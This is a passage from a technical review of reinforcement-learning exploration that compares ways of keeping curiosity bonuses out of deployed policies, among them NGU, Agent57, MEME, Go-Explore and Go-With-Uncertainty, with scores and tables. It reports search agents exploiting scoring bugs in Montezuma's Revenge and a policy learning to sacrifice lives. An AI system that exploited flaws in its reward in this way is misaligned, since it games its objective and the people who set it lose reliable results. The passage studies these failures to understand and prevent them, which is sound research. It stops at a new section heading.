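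Overestimated values were only part of the problem. When the researchers calculated the passive network's training targets from the active network's estimates, the passive network stopped overestimating but still performed poorly in all but the easiest games. In another experiment, they gave the passive network a copy of the trained active network's weights, then trained it on data from that fixed policy. Its performance soon collapsed in most games. Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the poor performance to scarce data about actions the active agent rarely takes, combined with the network's tendency to generalise wrongly about those actions. When the active agent took more random actions, the passive network did better relative to it, as expected if this explanation is right.

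The gap also shrank greatly when the passive network collected 10% to 20% of its training data itself, and it disappeared when the network collected half. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, include a similar step in a method for language models. A new model learns from a curious explorer's correct solutions, then trains on its own attempts without a bonus.

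Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, tested passive learning with DreamerV3, an agent that learns to predict its environment and trains its policy on imagined experience. In 31 robot and game tasks, passive agents often failed when trained on data from an agent that pursued only the task, and did even worse when trained on only the later, more expert half of that data. Training on an explorer's data generally solved this problem, though on two difficult tasks, data from pure exploration led to much lower scores than task data. On one of the two, a four-legged running task, an equal mix of task reward and exploration bonus could do better than task reward alone.

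The same experiments also compared retraining with training a task policy alongside the explorer, as the active agent did in the exploration runs. A passive agent trained from scratch on the finished record generally did better than that task policy. The passive agent had the whole record from the start, including the most rewarding episodes, while the task policy could train on those episodes only once the explorer had collected them.

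Chen, Shi and colleagues also let passive agents trained on task data collect some data of their own, and about 10% was enough to restore performance. An agent that collected data only when its predictions became unusually poor needed just under 6% on average.

### Retraining without a bonus and choosing the final policy

Retraining can also improve on an agent that never had a bonus. Su, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL*, trained ordinary SAC agents and then used IQL on their recorded experience. On a scale where SAC reaches 100 after 1.5 million steps, and with about a million steps for each method, retraining raised the score on a hammer task from 39 to 180 but lowered a two-legged walker's score from 96 to 83. The largest gains came on tasks where SAC was unstable or ineffective, often because rewards were sparse. Some of OOO's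 lead over its base methods may also come from retraining itself, so the frozen-bonus control is better evidence about the bonus than the average scores are.

The gains also depend on choosing a good policy during retraining. Su and colleagues set aside some of their environment steps to test policies and kept the best one. With a million steps in total, this raised the score in a large maze from 73 to 103. Mark's team avoided extra interaction by watching for warning signs in the value estimates, then shrinking the network or stopping early. They acknowledge that results can be sensitive to the retraining settings.

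*NFQ2.0* (2025) reached a similar conclusion in experiments on balancing a pole on a moving cart. It reports that learning separates well from exploration if the recorded data include good attempts, but that it is hard to tell without further testing which policy is best or when to stop training. Comparisons between retraining methods also depend on tuning. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), IQL overtook a rival method across 49 datasets only after the researchers had tuned both. A retrained policy may therefore score badly because of its training settings, even when the explorer's data are good and the bonus has been removed.

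## Agents that hold a range of policies

Retraining can start only after exploration ends, and the result can depend heavily on the settings of the second training run. Engineers can instead train curious and task-focused policies together and decide at the end which one to use. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues took this approach in *Never Give Up* (NGU), which holds 32 policies in a single neural network. The policies weight the curiosity bonus differently, from zero to 0.3. The zero-weight policy trains on task reward alone, and NGU's main scores come from it.

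### A bonus designed to last

Most novelty bonuses for visiting a place disappear once the agent knows it. The agent then has no reason to return, even if the place leads somewhere it has never been, and exploration falls back on random actions. NGU instead uses a bonus meant to keep working throughout training. The bonus can be permanent because the zero-weight policy ignores it.

The bonus has two parts, which NGU multiplies together. The first measures novelty within the current episode. The agent stores a summary of each observation since the episode began and compares every new summary with the ten most similar ones in memory. Similarity is 1 for identical summaries and close to 0 for very different ones:

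within-episode bonus = 1 / (√(sum of the ten similarities) + 0.001)

This approximates the count bonus 1/√n. If the memory holds four near-copies of the current observation and nothing else like it, the bonus is about 0.5. Because the calculation uses only ten memories, the bonus can't fall below about 0.32, however long the agent stays in one place. A curious policy therefore receives some bonus at every step, which rewards it for staying alive.

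The summaries come from a network trained to predict which action the agent took between two consecutive observations. Passing traffic, for example, doesn't help it predict the action, so the network tends to leave it out. Puigdomènech Badia's team tested this in mazes with no task reward, where the walls changed colour at random on every step and touching one ended the episode. An agent with plain RND learned to avoid the walls but not to explore, since the changing colours made even stepping back and forth look new. NGU's curious policy followed each corridor as far as it could before turning back.

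The second part uses RND to measure novelty over the whole of training. It multiplies the within-episode bonus by

min(max(α, 1), 5), where α = 1 + (error − average error) / standard deviation

An RND error two standard deviations above average triples the within-episode bonus, while an average or smaller error leaves it unchanged. Long-term familiarity can therefore remove this increase but never the within-episode bonus itself.

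### One network for 32 policies

NGU builds on R2D2, a Q-learning agent that has a memory and plays 256 copies of a game at once. The network receives the observation and a label for the bonus weight λ, and it estimates the value of each action under that weight. Using the label for λ = 0 and taking the highest-valued action gives the zero-weight policy. The weights cluster at the two ends of the range, with eleven at about 0.01 or less and twelve at 0.29 or more.

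Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues varied the number of policies on eight games. The table shows average scores on five of those games. The single-policy row uses λ = 0.3, and the other rows give the scores of the zero-weight policy.

| Number of policies | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Private Eye | Pong | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,700 | 9,400 | 60,600 | −9.4 | 864 |
| 2 | 11,100 | −1.6 | 40,600 | 20.6 | 576 |
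| 8 | 7,800 | −1.9 | 38,500 | 20.0 | 524 |
| 16 | 9,500 | 5,000 | 52,000 | 17.2 | 549 |
| 32 | 10,400 | 8,400 | 100,000 | 19.6 | 533 |

In *Pong*, the bonus conflicted with the task, and adding one zero-weight policy fixed this. *Pitfall!* needed many more policies. A curious policy could score there alone, but a zero-weight policy with one or seven curious partners scored nothing. The team's explanation is that very curious and purely task-focused policies behave too differently to learn much from each other, and that policies with intermediate weights help them do so. The results fit this, although each average covers only three runs and the 32-policy score on *Pitfall!* has an error of 4,500. The gains on *Private Eye* look larger than they are, because beyond 40,000 points the game has only two large rewards left, each worth about 30,000.

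In DEEP, DeRL and OOO, the task policy learns from the explorer's data. By default, NGU's policies learn only from steps taken with their own bonus weight, so the zero-weight policy benefits from the others' exploration through the shared network. When half of each policy's training data came from the other policies, the score rose to 12,000 on *Montezuma's Revenge* but fell to 5,100 on *Pitfall!* and 58,800 on *Private Eye*. The NGU paper concludes that most of the benefit came from sharing network weights.

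Sharing also hurt performance on *Breakout*, where the zero-weight policies scored far below the single curious policy's 864. A conflict between two sets of values in one network is a better explanation than the team's suspicion that what the network learned from the bonus was interfering with the task. The single policy's network also learned from the bonus, so the bonus can't have made its features useless for *Breakout*. A conflict would also account for the loss appearing in full with only two policies.

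### How the zero-weight policy scored

The team also ran NGU on all 57 games in the standard Atari set, testing the same trained network with λ = 0 and with λ = 0.3. They compared both with a version of R2D2 trained without a bonus.

| Game | R2D2, no bonus | NGU, λ = 0 | NGU, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 100 | 99.7 | 3.8 |
| Pong | 20.9 | 19.6 | −9.7 |
| Private Eye | 31,500 | 100,000 | 65,600 |
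| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,300 | 10,400 | 16,800 |
| Zaxxon | 94,800 | 111,100 | 190,100 |
| Surround | 9.8 | −9.6 | −7.3 |
| Ice Hockey | 85.1 | −4.1 | −0.5 |

The zero-weight policy scored higher than the most curious one in 45 games, lower in 11 and the same in one. The difference is especially clear in *Boxing*, where changing the label turns poor play into nearly perfect play, even though the two policies share nearly all their weights. The zero-weight policy therefore didn't have to act on what the network learned from the bonus.

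The zero-weight policy scored lower than R2D2 in 37 games, higher in 18 and the same in two. Many of the differences are small, but the policy failed outright at *Surround* and *Ice Hockey*. The bonus doesn't account for all of the lower scores, because NGU divides its experience among 32 policies, while R2D2 uses the same amount to train one.

*Montezuma's Revenge* shows why a curious policy can score higher. Opening a door with a key earns 300 points and uses up the key. To finish the first level, the agent has to save two keys for the last two doors and pass up easier points on the way. The curious policy reached the second level more often, and that level has more points to collect.

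### Separate networks for task and bonus

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues examined NGU's failures when they designed Agent57. They built a small test called random coin, an empty room of 15 by 15 squares with a randomly placed coin. Picking up the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts up to 200 steps. The best policy for the task reward walks straight to the coin, while the best policy for the curiosity bonus avoids it to keep visiting new squares.

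One network has to estimate very different values for the two policies. If every new square gave a bonus of 1, wandering for 200 steps with λ = 0.3 and γ = 0.99 would be worth about 26, while the coin is worth at most 1. NGU's zero-weight policy increasingly failed to collect the coin as the researchers raised the maximum bonus weight.

Agent57 therefore uses two networks:

Q(s, a, λ) = Q_task(s, a, λ) + λ × Q_bonus(s, a, λ)

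One network learns only from task rewards and the other only from bonuses. With exact value tables, this provably gives the same policies as a single network, but in practice each network can adjust to the size and variability of its own reward. With this change, the zero-weight policy still worked with much larger bonus weights in the random coin room. On *Surround*, NGU's score rose from about the level of random play to 9.8 (the maximum is 10).

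Whitney and colleagues found that separate value functions made their mixed-objective agent worse. In Agent57, however, one policy sets λ to zero, so the bonus network does not affect its decisions. The separation is still incomplete because all 32 policies share the task network. That network also has to estimate how much task reward the policies that use the bonus will earn, and it trains on their episodes.

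### Choosing a policy for each episode

NGU gives its policies equal shares of the experience, even in games where exploration is useless. Agent57 instead chooses among its 32 policies with a bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly picks an option and learns which ones give the best results. The result here is the total task reward from one episode, excluding the bonus.

Each copy of the game has its own bandit. At the start of an episode, it picks a policy at random half the time. Otherwise, it picks the one with the highest value of

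average task return + 1/√n

where both the average and n, the number of times it has chosen that policy, cover only the last 160 episodes. Older results drop out because the policies keep changing. The second term is itself a small count bonus for policies the bandit has rarely tried.

The policies also differ in their discount factors, which range from 0.99 to 0.9999. At 0.9999, a reward 1,000 steps away still counts for 90% of its value, while at 0.99 it counts for almost nothing. *Skiing* needs a high discount factor because the penalty for a missed gate comes only at the end of the run. A discount factor of 0.9999 makes learning unstable in many other games, so being able to choose it only where it helps is a large advantage.

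To measure this advantage separately, the team gave R2D2 a bandit that chose among discount factors, with no exploration bonus. In the next table, a random player scores 0 and an average human scores 100. The fifth percentile shows how an agent does on its worst games.

| Agent | Exploration bonus | Games above human level | Median score | Fifth percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | No | 52 | 1,458 | 48 |
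| R2D2 with bandit | No | 54 | 2,358 | 93 |
| NGU | Yes | 51 | 1,360 | 64 |
| Agent57 | Yes | 57 | 1,933 | 117 |

Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to score above the human average in all 57 games. It did so in 51 of them within 5 billion frames of play but needed 78 billion for the last, *Skiing*.

The curiosity bonus was essential to this record in only a few games. R2D2 with a bandit, which has no such bonus, scored higher than Agent57 in 44 games, though often by very little. It stayed below human level only in *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall!* and *Private Eye*, all of which are hard to explore.

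### No bonus or the best score

NGU deploys the zero-weight policy. Agent57 instead deploys whichever of its 32 policies has the highest average task return, and only one of those has a bonus weight of exactly zero. A separate evaluation process chooses the policy with its own bandit, alternating between five episodes of trying out policies and five with the one that has the highest average so far. Only the latter episodes count towards the reported score.

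Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues describe which policies the evaluator chose in six games. In *Hero*, it generally chose a high bonus weight and a low discount factor throughout training. In *Gravitar*, *Crazy Climber*, *Beam Rider* and *James Bond*, it chose curious policies early on and later moved towards less curious ones with higher discounts. In *Skiing*, it quickly settled on a high discount. They give no count for all 57 games, so it is unclear how many of the final scores came from policies with a substantial bonus weight. As a rough comparison, choosing the better of NGU's two extreme policies in each game would have meant deploying the most curious one in 11 of 57.

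The evaluator's choice of a curious policy doesn't prove that curiosity raised the score. Agent57 pairs low bonus weights with high discount factors and high weights with low ones. A low discount factor may have worked better on *Hero*, and the bandit could select one only together with a high bonus weight. In NGU, which used a narrower range of discount factors, the zero-weight policy scored slightly higher on *Hero* than the most curious one, with 69,400 points against 64,200.

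The same pairing gives Agent57's zero-weight policy a discount of 0.9999, which makes learning unstable in many games. An engineer who wanted to deploy a policy with no bonus would do better to include several zero-weight policies with different discounts. R2D2 with a bandit is in effect such a set, but it has no policies with a curiosity bonus to help it explore.

Many of the nonzero weights are also tiny, and the six smallest are all below 0.001. By the inequality for the mixed objective, a policy with λ = 0.0007 would give up one point of task reward only for more than about 1,400 points of bonus, while a policy with λ = 0.3 would do so for a little over three. The first would seek novelty mainly when it lost almost no task reward by doing so, while the second could give up a lot of task reward for it. Readers therefore need the deployed weight's value, not just the fact that it was nonzero,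 to judge how much the bonus could affect behaviour.

Choosing by score screens out policies that lose many points to detours, but it doesn't penalise detours that lose no points during the evaluation. If a cleaning robot's score depends only on clean floors, a policy that inspects cupboards after finishing the job will score as well as one that stops. A curious policy may also rank first in a test building where little is new, then wander when the owner moves the robot to another building. Choosing the zero-weight policy removes the incentive for detours in both cases, but that policy can score lower, as it did for NGU on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

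### MEME and the return to a shared network

Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, set out to make Agent57 learn from much less data. Their agent, MEME, passed the human average in all 57 games within 390 million frames, compared with Agent57's 78 billion. MEME holds 16 policies with bonus weights from zero to 0.1.

MEME changes the training loss so that every policy learns from every episode. Half of the loss comes from the policy that was acting, and the other half is an average over all 16 policies. The policy with zero weight on the curiosity bonus therefore learns directly from steps taken by the policies that receive the bonus, using only the task rewards. Mixing data this way had slightly hurt NGU on hard games, but it tended to speed up MEME's learning in most of the eight test games.

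Learning faster made the agent less stable, so MEME makes several other changes to compensate. Q-learning agents usually compute their learning targets from an older copy of the network, which slows the spread of new information. MEME uses the current network instead, and skips an update when the current estimate is already far from the older copy's and the update would push it further away. Removing these two changes together hurt performance more than removing any other component. MEME also rescales each policy's errors so that policies with large values don't dominate training.

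MEME's most important change for separation is that it merges most of Agent57's two networks. The task and bonus value estimates have separate final layers but share all earlier layers, which saves computation and lets both use the same basic features. MEME also trains on the error in the combined value, whereas Agent57 trained each part on its own error. Kapturowski and colleagues acknowledge that the two parts then no longer strictly represent task value and bonus value. A version with a single output for the combined value performed about as well.

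Despite the merger, MEME scored 9.8 on *Surround*, where NGU's shared network had failed. This suggests that NGU failed partly because of unstable learning and clashing value scales, and that sharing a network doesn't make failure inevitable. Other differences between the agents may also have contributed to MEME's score. Its largest bonus weight is a third of NGU's, and its evaluators, like Agent57's, use the policy with the best task return. The MEME paper doesn't report which policies they chose.

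MEME improves on Agent57 more in learning speed than in final performance. Its median score was 1,185 after 1 billion frames, while Agent57's was 1,933 after 90 billion.

### Useful transfer and unwanted carry-over

In all three agents, the zero-weight policy shares network weights with policies that train on a bonus. This can help because a network that has learned from a curious policy how to climb ladders and avoid skulls can use the same skills to collect points. Sharing could also carry over a preference for novelty. The risk is greatest in unfamiliar situations, where the zero-weight policy has little data of its own and the network must generalise from similar inputs. In NGU, these inputs include the same situation with a different label, for which the learned values include the bonus.

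This kind of leak is less likely in Agent57. The task network may generalise from a curious policy's estimates, but these predict only that policy's task reward, without the bonus. MEME partly restores the risk. The final outputs for the zero-weight policy train on task reward alone, but the layers beneath them learn from errors that include the bonus.

The zero-weight policy also receives the bonus as an input. All three agents feed the previous step's bonus into the network, including during evaluation. NGU uses this input because the bonus depends on what has happened earlier in the episode, which a single screen doesn't show. The zero-weight policy isn't rewarded for a high bonus, but it can still respond to one. It might learn that high bonuses tend to come before points in a particular game, and then pursue them even where they don't lead to points.

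The change from one network to two comes closest to a test that separates useful transfer from interference. When Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues gave NGU separate networks but no bandit, the failure on *Surround* disappeared. The agent scored 11,500 on *Montezuma's Revenge* and 15,200 on *Pitfall!*, well above the human averages of 4,800 and 6,500, even though its task network never trained on the bonus. Some of the useful transfer may therefore come from task rewards in the curious policies' episodes rather than from features shaped by the bonus.

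It is unclear how much splitting the network reduced transfer. In the same paper, single-network NGU averaged 19,100 on *Montezuma's Revenge* and 15,300 on *Pitfall!*. Both averages were higher than in the original NGU tests, but they had errors of 12,600 and 15,100. On *Private Eye*, single-network NGU scored 100,300, compared with 64,000 with separate networks.

These comparisons also measured only scores. If a policy misses the coin in the random coin room, its score can't show whether it was looking for new squares or had learned poor values. None of the three papers reports an experiment that distinguishes these causes or tests whether a zero-weight policy prefers useless novelty. Such an experiment could compare the zero-weight policy with a second one trained in a fresh network, on the same recorded episodes and with no bonus as an input.

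## Systems that search first and train a policy afterwards

In NGU, Agent57 and MEME, the policy with zero bonus weight shares at least part of its network with curious policies, so their training can influence its behaviour. Engineers can rule out this influence by exploring with a search program instead of a curious policy. The program looks for high-scoring routes through a simulator, and the engineers then train a new network on task reward, using those routes as a guide. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) introduced a system of this kind, and *First return, then explore*, by the same team, developed it further.

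### How Go-Explore searches

Go-Explore was designed to address two weaknesses of curiosity bonuses. The first, which Ecoffet and colleagues call detachment, arises because an ordinary bonus runs out. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes, explores half of the west maze, then drifts by chance into the east one. By the time it finishes there, its network may have forgotten how to reach the unexplored half of the west maze, and the way there no longer earns a bonus. NGU's lasting bonus also addresses this problem.

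The second weakness, derailment, comes from the random actions that agents take to explore. If an unexplored area lies 200 precise actions away and the agent acts at random 1% of the time, only about 13% of its attempts will contain no random actions.

Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, grouped into cells so that similar situations count as one. In the 2019 version, a cell is a game screen shrunk to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels with eight levels of brightness. For each cell, the archive holds the best route found so far, its score and a saved copy of the simulator's state. The search repeats four steps:

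1. Choose a cell from the archive, favouring those that the search has rarely visited.
2. Return to it by loading the saved state.
3. Explore from there with 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that the character keeps moving in one direction.
4. Add any new cells to the archive. If the search has reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score by a shorter route, replace the old route and saved state.

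In the later version, Ecoffet and colleagues give each cell a selection weight of 1/√(n+1), where n is the number of exploration rounds that have visited it. The formula is almost the same as that of a count bonus, but the weight only determines where the next attempt starts, and no policy is trained to maximise it.

The original search has no policy. It returns to earlier states by loading saved copies and explores at random, so it needs no neural network. Its output is a list of actions that works only from one exact starting point. When the search ends, there is no trained network that could retain a preference for novelty.

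Ecoffet and colleagues compared this search with a curious policy on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf. Both methods used the same cells. PPO with a count bonus found no reward in 2 billion frames, while the search reliably found successful routes within 20 million. The curious agents did learn to grasp the object, but in 18 of the 20 runs examined, they touched it at least ten times as often as they grasped it, which is consistent with derailment. The search could reload the moment after a successful grasp, while the curious agents had to repeat the grasp every time, so the result shows the value of saved states as much as the weakness of the bonus.

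### Training backwards from the end

A fixed list of actions fails as soon as anything in the game varies. Researchers often test Atari agents with sticky actions, which give the game a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of taking its current one. Go-Explore searches a deterministic version of the game and deals with this variation afterwards.

The training phase uses the backward algorithm, which Tim Salimans and Richard Chen published in 2018. PPO trains a new network from a point near the end of a saved route until the network regularly scores at least as much as the route did from that point. The starting point then moves back a little, and training continues this way until the network can play from the beginning. The policy never has to search far for a reward, because each new stretch leads to a situation it already handles.

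Ecoffet and colleagues found that only 40% of their attempts to train a policy from a single route succeeded, while all five attempts using ten routes from separate searches succeeded.

The policy learns from the game's score and doesn't have to copy the route, and discounting again penalises detours. Ecoffet and colleagues observed that training removed unnecessary actions, such as walking into a dead end and back. In their videos, the final policies move efficiently, while agents trained with curiosity bonuses wander into dead ends and jump needlessly. This evidence about behaviour is unusually direct but informal. The curiosity-trained agents were different systems, and their bonuses stayed in their training objective to the end.

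Backward training can also fail on a high-scoring route. On *Pitfall!*, the 2019 search, which used cells based on the character's position and room, found routes worth about 70,000 points on average. Training failed on these full-length routes, possibly because some rooms look alike but require different actions. It succeeded on shortened routes, and the resulting policies averaged 59,494 points, more than any of the shortened routes had earned.

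Some routes can't become reliable policies. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a busy road. In a deterministic simulator, the search can find a sequence of steps that happens to miss every car. Because this route is shorter than the one over a nearby bridge, it replaces the bridge route in the archive. But no policy can cross the road safely once the traffic varies.

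### When the explorer is the final policy

Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that doesn't need to reload saved states. It trains a goal-conditioned policy, a network that receives a target cell along with the game screen. To return to a cell in the archive, the policy follows the stored route one cell at a time. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching each target along the way and 3 for reaching the last, plus the game's reward, limited to the range −2 to 2.

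Once the policy reaches its target, the program half the time takes random actions and half the time gives the policy new targets, including neighbouring cells that are not yet in the archive. On both *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall!*, the program found about four times as many new cells by using the policy as by taking random actions.

In this version, the team scored the exploring policy itself, without a second training stage. At test time, they gave it the highest-scoring cell in the archive as its goal. It averaged 97,728 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* and 20,093 on *Pitfall!*. Sticky actions were on throughout training and testing, but the cells used knowledge of each game, such as room numbers.

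The policy still has less reason to seek novelty than one trained on a curiosity bonus. Its extra reward is for reaching the cell it was given, whether new or familiar. A separate rule picks that cell, and the team replaced the rule at test time. The policy could still repeat a detour, because it is also rewarded for following the stored route. It can skip at most nine cells at a time, so it would miss its next target if it cut out a long detour in one step. The team did not test whether the policy would approach unfamiliar places on its own.

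### Go-With-Uncertainty

Go-Explore depends on good cells, because the search may overlook an important situation if it looks the same as a familiar one after shrinking. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) presents Go-With-Uncertainty (GowU), a search method from Google Research that has no cells. GowU runs many copies of the simulator, called particles, at once and repeatedly replaces failed copies with promising ones. On Atari, it uses 128 particles in four groups of 32.

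On *Montezuma's Revenge*, each group works as follows:

1. Each particle picks a random action and holds it for 5 to 15 steps, with a 20% chance of a different random action at each step. It stops early if it earns a reward or loses a life.
2. The program picks a winner from the surviving particles. The highest score wins, and the highest RND error breaks ties.
3. Particles that lost a life restart from a copy of the winner's state, while the other survivors carry on from where they are.
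4. After 10 to 20 rounds, the whole group restarts from the winner's state.

If every particle in a group fails, each goes back one to three saved states and tries again. A group also restarts from the overall winner if its own best score is lower.

Rewards are rare in these games, so many particles have equal scores and the RND error often decides the winner. When Mhammedi and Cohan chose winners at random instead, the search did not finish the first level. The search therefore depends on novelty, but uses it only to rank states, and no network learns which actions lead to unfamiliar screens.

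David Aldous and Umesh Vazirani analysed the idea of copying winners in 1994. Mhammedi and Cohan illustrate it with a path that forks at every level. One branch continues the path, and the other leads into a growing maze of dead ends. With 20 forks, a single random walker has about a one-in-a-million chance of choosing correctly every time.

Now suppose that many particles set out together. At each step, two-thirds of those in the maze hit a dead end and restart as copies of random survivors. If a share x of all particles is on the right path, half of them take the correct branch at the next fork. The survivors make up x + (1 − x)/3 of the population, so after copying, the share on the right path is

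x′ = (x/2) / [x + (1 − x)/3] = 3x / (2 + 4x)

Starting from 1, the share falls to 1/2, then 3/8, then 9/28, but it never drops below 1/4. A reasonably large population will therefore almost always keep some particles on the path. This works because particles that take a wrong turn soon die. If wrong turns were harmless, the share would halve at every fork, and the search would need another way to identify promising particles, such as the RND ranking.

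After the search, GowU traces the highest-scoring particle back to the start, keeping the saved states along the way and discarding the actions. Mhammedi and Cohan then train a new policy with their own version of the backward algorithm, using ten routes from ten searches. For Atari games, they split each route into up to ten segments and train on all of them at once. A segment's starting point moves back when at least 20% of recent attempts match the route's score, and forward when fewer do. At the beginning of the game, the requirement rises to 95%.

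The policy trains only on the original task rewards, clipped or rescaled for the Atari games. These rewards do not include the RND error, and the network has never trained on a bonus, so neither a current bonus nor past training on one can affect the policy. The search influences the policy only through the starting states and the scores the policy has to match.

In the later version of Go-Explore, Ecoffet and colleagues added some imitation of recorded actions that led to a higher return than the network expected, which could pass detours on to the policy. GowU also avoids this small risk, because it has no recorded actions to imitate.

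### Scores on games and robot tasks

The next table gives average scores with sticky actions during testing. The Go-Explore column is for the version that reloads saved states and uses cells without game-specific knowledge.

| Game | GowU search | GowU policy | Go-Explore policy | MEME | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 98,249 | 196,312 | 43,791 | 9,429 | 8,152 |
| Pitfall! | 54,440 | 101,972 | 6,954 | 7,821 | −3 |
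| Venture | 5,012 | 6,436 | 2,281 | 2,583 | 1,859 |

Mhammedi and Cohan list 6,945 for Go-Explore on *Pitfall!*, but that is the score of its search. The trained policies averaged 6,954.

GowU outscored Go-Explore by a large and consistent margin. Even the worst of its ten training runs on *Montezuma's Revenge* averaged 130,501. GowU's search was also harder, because it explored with sticky actions on, whereas Go-Explore searched a deterministic game. Neither MEME nor RND can reload saved states, so GowU's lead over them partly reflects its access to the simulator.

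GowU's results don't depend on hand-designed cells, but its search used a few game-specific rules. On *Pitfall!*, the search treated any loss of points as a failure and kept resetting the game's 20-minute timer. The timer was active again during policy training and testing. Ecoffet and colleagues had already reached 102,571 on *Pitfall!* and 1,731,645 on *Montezuma's Revenge* using cells based on game knowledge. GowU comes close to the *Pitfall!* score with much less help but remains far below the *Montezuma's Revenge* score.

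On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the final policies scored about twice as much as the searches they learned from. Some of the best policies walk back and forth between the first room and the next until a key in the first room reappears, which saves them from fetching keys from distant rooms. Mhammedi and Cohan regard the key's reappearance as a feature of the game, since some levels require the same key several times. Walking back and forth is the opposite of novelty-seeking, because the policy stays in two familiar rooms when that earns points sooner.

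GowU also worked on simulated robots. A hand with 24 degrees of freedom hammered in a nail in 100.0% of tests, opened a door in 98.1%, and moved a ball to a target in 95.2%. A four-legged robot reached its goal in a maze in 96.1% of tests. The policies used camera images as input, and their only training reward was for completing the task.

The hand's search also used a reward for first touching the handle, hammer or ball, and treated losing contact as a failure. Mhammedi and Cohan dropped both rules before training the policy. Separating the two stages therefore lets engineers use crude aids to exploration, as well as novelty, without leaving them in the final objective.

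### The cost of searching and training

Both searches need a simulator that can save and reload its exact state. In the 2019 experiments, Ecoffet and colleagues needed an average of 640 million frames to finish the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* in the runs that succeeded. They estimate that replaying each route from the start, instead of reloading a saved state, would have raised this to 33 billion, and would have raised the full *Pitfall!* search from 4 billion to about 1,060 billion. A physical robot can't reload an earlier moment, and replaying recorded actions works only if the same actions always produce the same result.

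Training the policy then requires far more resources than a single search. However, each GowU policy learns from ten searches, so it is fairer to compare training with all ten. In the next table, the search figures for the robot tasks are ten times the average needed to find one successful route, and the training figures are medians.

| Task | Ten searches, million frames | Policy training, million frames |
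|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,000 | 15,000 to 20,000 |
| Hammer | 0.3 | 9.9 |
| Door | 2.7 | 27.6 |
| Moving a ball | 2.8 | 221.7 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 101.6 | 119.2 |

In the ball task, training the policy used about 80 times as many frames as the searches did, but in the maze it used only slightly more. The ball and its target move a long way between episodes, so the policy has to handle many arrangements that did not occur in the searches. In the maze, the goal moves only slightly, and the hard part is finding it.

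Frame counts also understate how much computation training takes relative to Go-Explore's search, which runs no neural network. The 2019 search on *Montezuma's Revenge* took about 27 hours on one machine with 22 processor cores, while training a policy took 2.4 days on 16 graphics processors. Ecoffet and colleagues later searched all 55 Atari games in their test set but trained policies for only 11. They judged that training policies for the other 44 would take too much computation, given that existing methods could already play those games well.

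### Bugs that earn task reward

Keeping the curiosity bonus out of training does not fix flaws in the task reward. A thorough search is good at finding such flaws, and the final policy trains on the same reward.

Go-Explore found a bug in the last room of a level of *Montezuma's Revenge*. The game normally moves the player to the next level after a short time, but a particular sequence of actions prevents this, and gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. In the 2019 experiment, 57 searches finished the first level, and in 51 of them the highest-scoring route used this bug. Ecoffet and colleagues removed such routes before training, so the policies did not learn from them.

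Mhammedi and Cohan discovered another bug in the same game. In the middle room of each level, the character can jump left from a rope towards the platform where a skull rolls. If the character is carrying a key when it touches the platform, the key disappears and the player earns points. Since the key in the first room reappears, the character can repeat this forever.

GowU's selection rule makes such a bug especially disruptive. A particle that exploits the bug gets a higher score and becomes the winner, so every group with a lower score restarts from its state. The RND error can't correct this, because it only breaks ties. The population would then stay on one level and collect points. To prevent this, Mhammedi and Cohan wrote a detector that recognises the room and the jump, and treats the particle as having failed.

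Neither paper shows a final policy learning to exploit one of these bugs, because the researchers blocked the bugs first. Otherwise, backward training would have encouraged the policy to exploit them. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, GowU's training counts an attempt as successful only if it scores at least as much as the demonstrated route. If part of that score came from a bug, the policy would have to use the bug too or make up the points elsewhere. Blocking the bug during the search is only a partial safeguard, because the game still rewards the jump during policy training and the policy could discover it without a demonstration.

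The two-stage design lets engineers intervene before training, when they can inspect ten routes far more easily than they could inspect a network afterwards. This only helps if they recognise what is wrong. Both teams could see that a character was collecting points without making progress, but a subtler flaw might look like skilful play.

A route can also be undesirable without using a bug. In the robot shelf task, Ecoffet and colleagues found some routes that placed the object gently and others that threw it onto the shelf, and both kinds earned the reward. If a policy learned from a throwing route, further training would not push it to become gentler unless throwing earned the reward less reliably.

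### What the explorer does during training

Separation limits what the final policy learns, but not what the explorer does to collect the data. GowU finds a way past an obstacle by letting many particles fail and copying one that doesn't. In a simulator, each failure only requires a reload, but on a physical robot the same method could mean thousands of falls and collisions. A curious policy that gathers data for a separate task policy can also cause damage. If a cleaning robot breaks a vase while exploring, the vase stays broken after the exploration policy is discarded.

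The version of Go-Explore that works without reloading is the most likely of these systems to run outside a simulator, and it shows how an explorer can learn to accept damage. Losing a life in *Montezuma's Revenge* carried no penalty, and Ecoffet and colleagues report that the policy learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance faster. It often reached the end of a level with no lives to spare, and a bug in the game then stopped it from advancing. The team therefore ended each episode at the first death, so dying no longer helped. They also scored this same policy, so the finished agent would otherwise have sacrificed lives too.

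Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that engineers could make real-world learning safer by directing a search to find many different simulated catastrophes, then using them to train more careful agents. But the simulator would have to represent the damage. If vases can't break in a simulated home, the search won't record a broken vase as a catastrophe, and the robot won't learn to avoid breaking one.

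## Tests of what remains when the bonus is gone

The designs described so far all try to keep a curiosity bonus away from the deployed policy. The value of that effort depends partly on whether a policy trained with a bonus keeps seeking novelty after the bonus is gone. If the habit fades quickly, engineers could explore with a single policy, switch the bonus off and train a little longer, but if it lasts, they need a policy that never trained on the bonus.

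### Four reasons an agent may keep exploring

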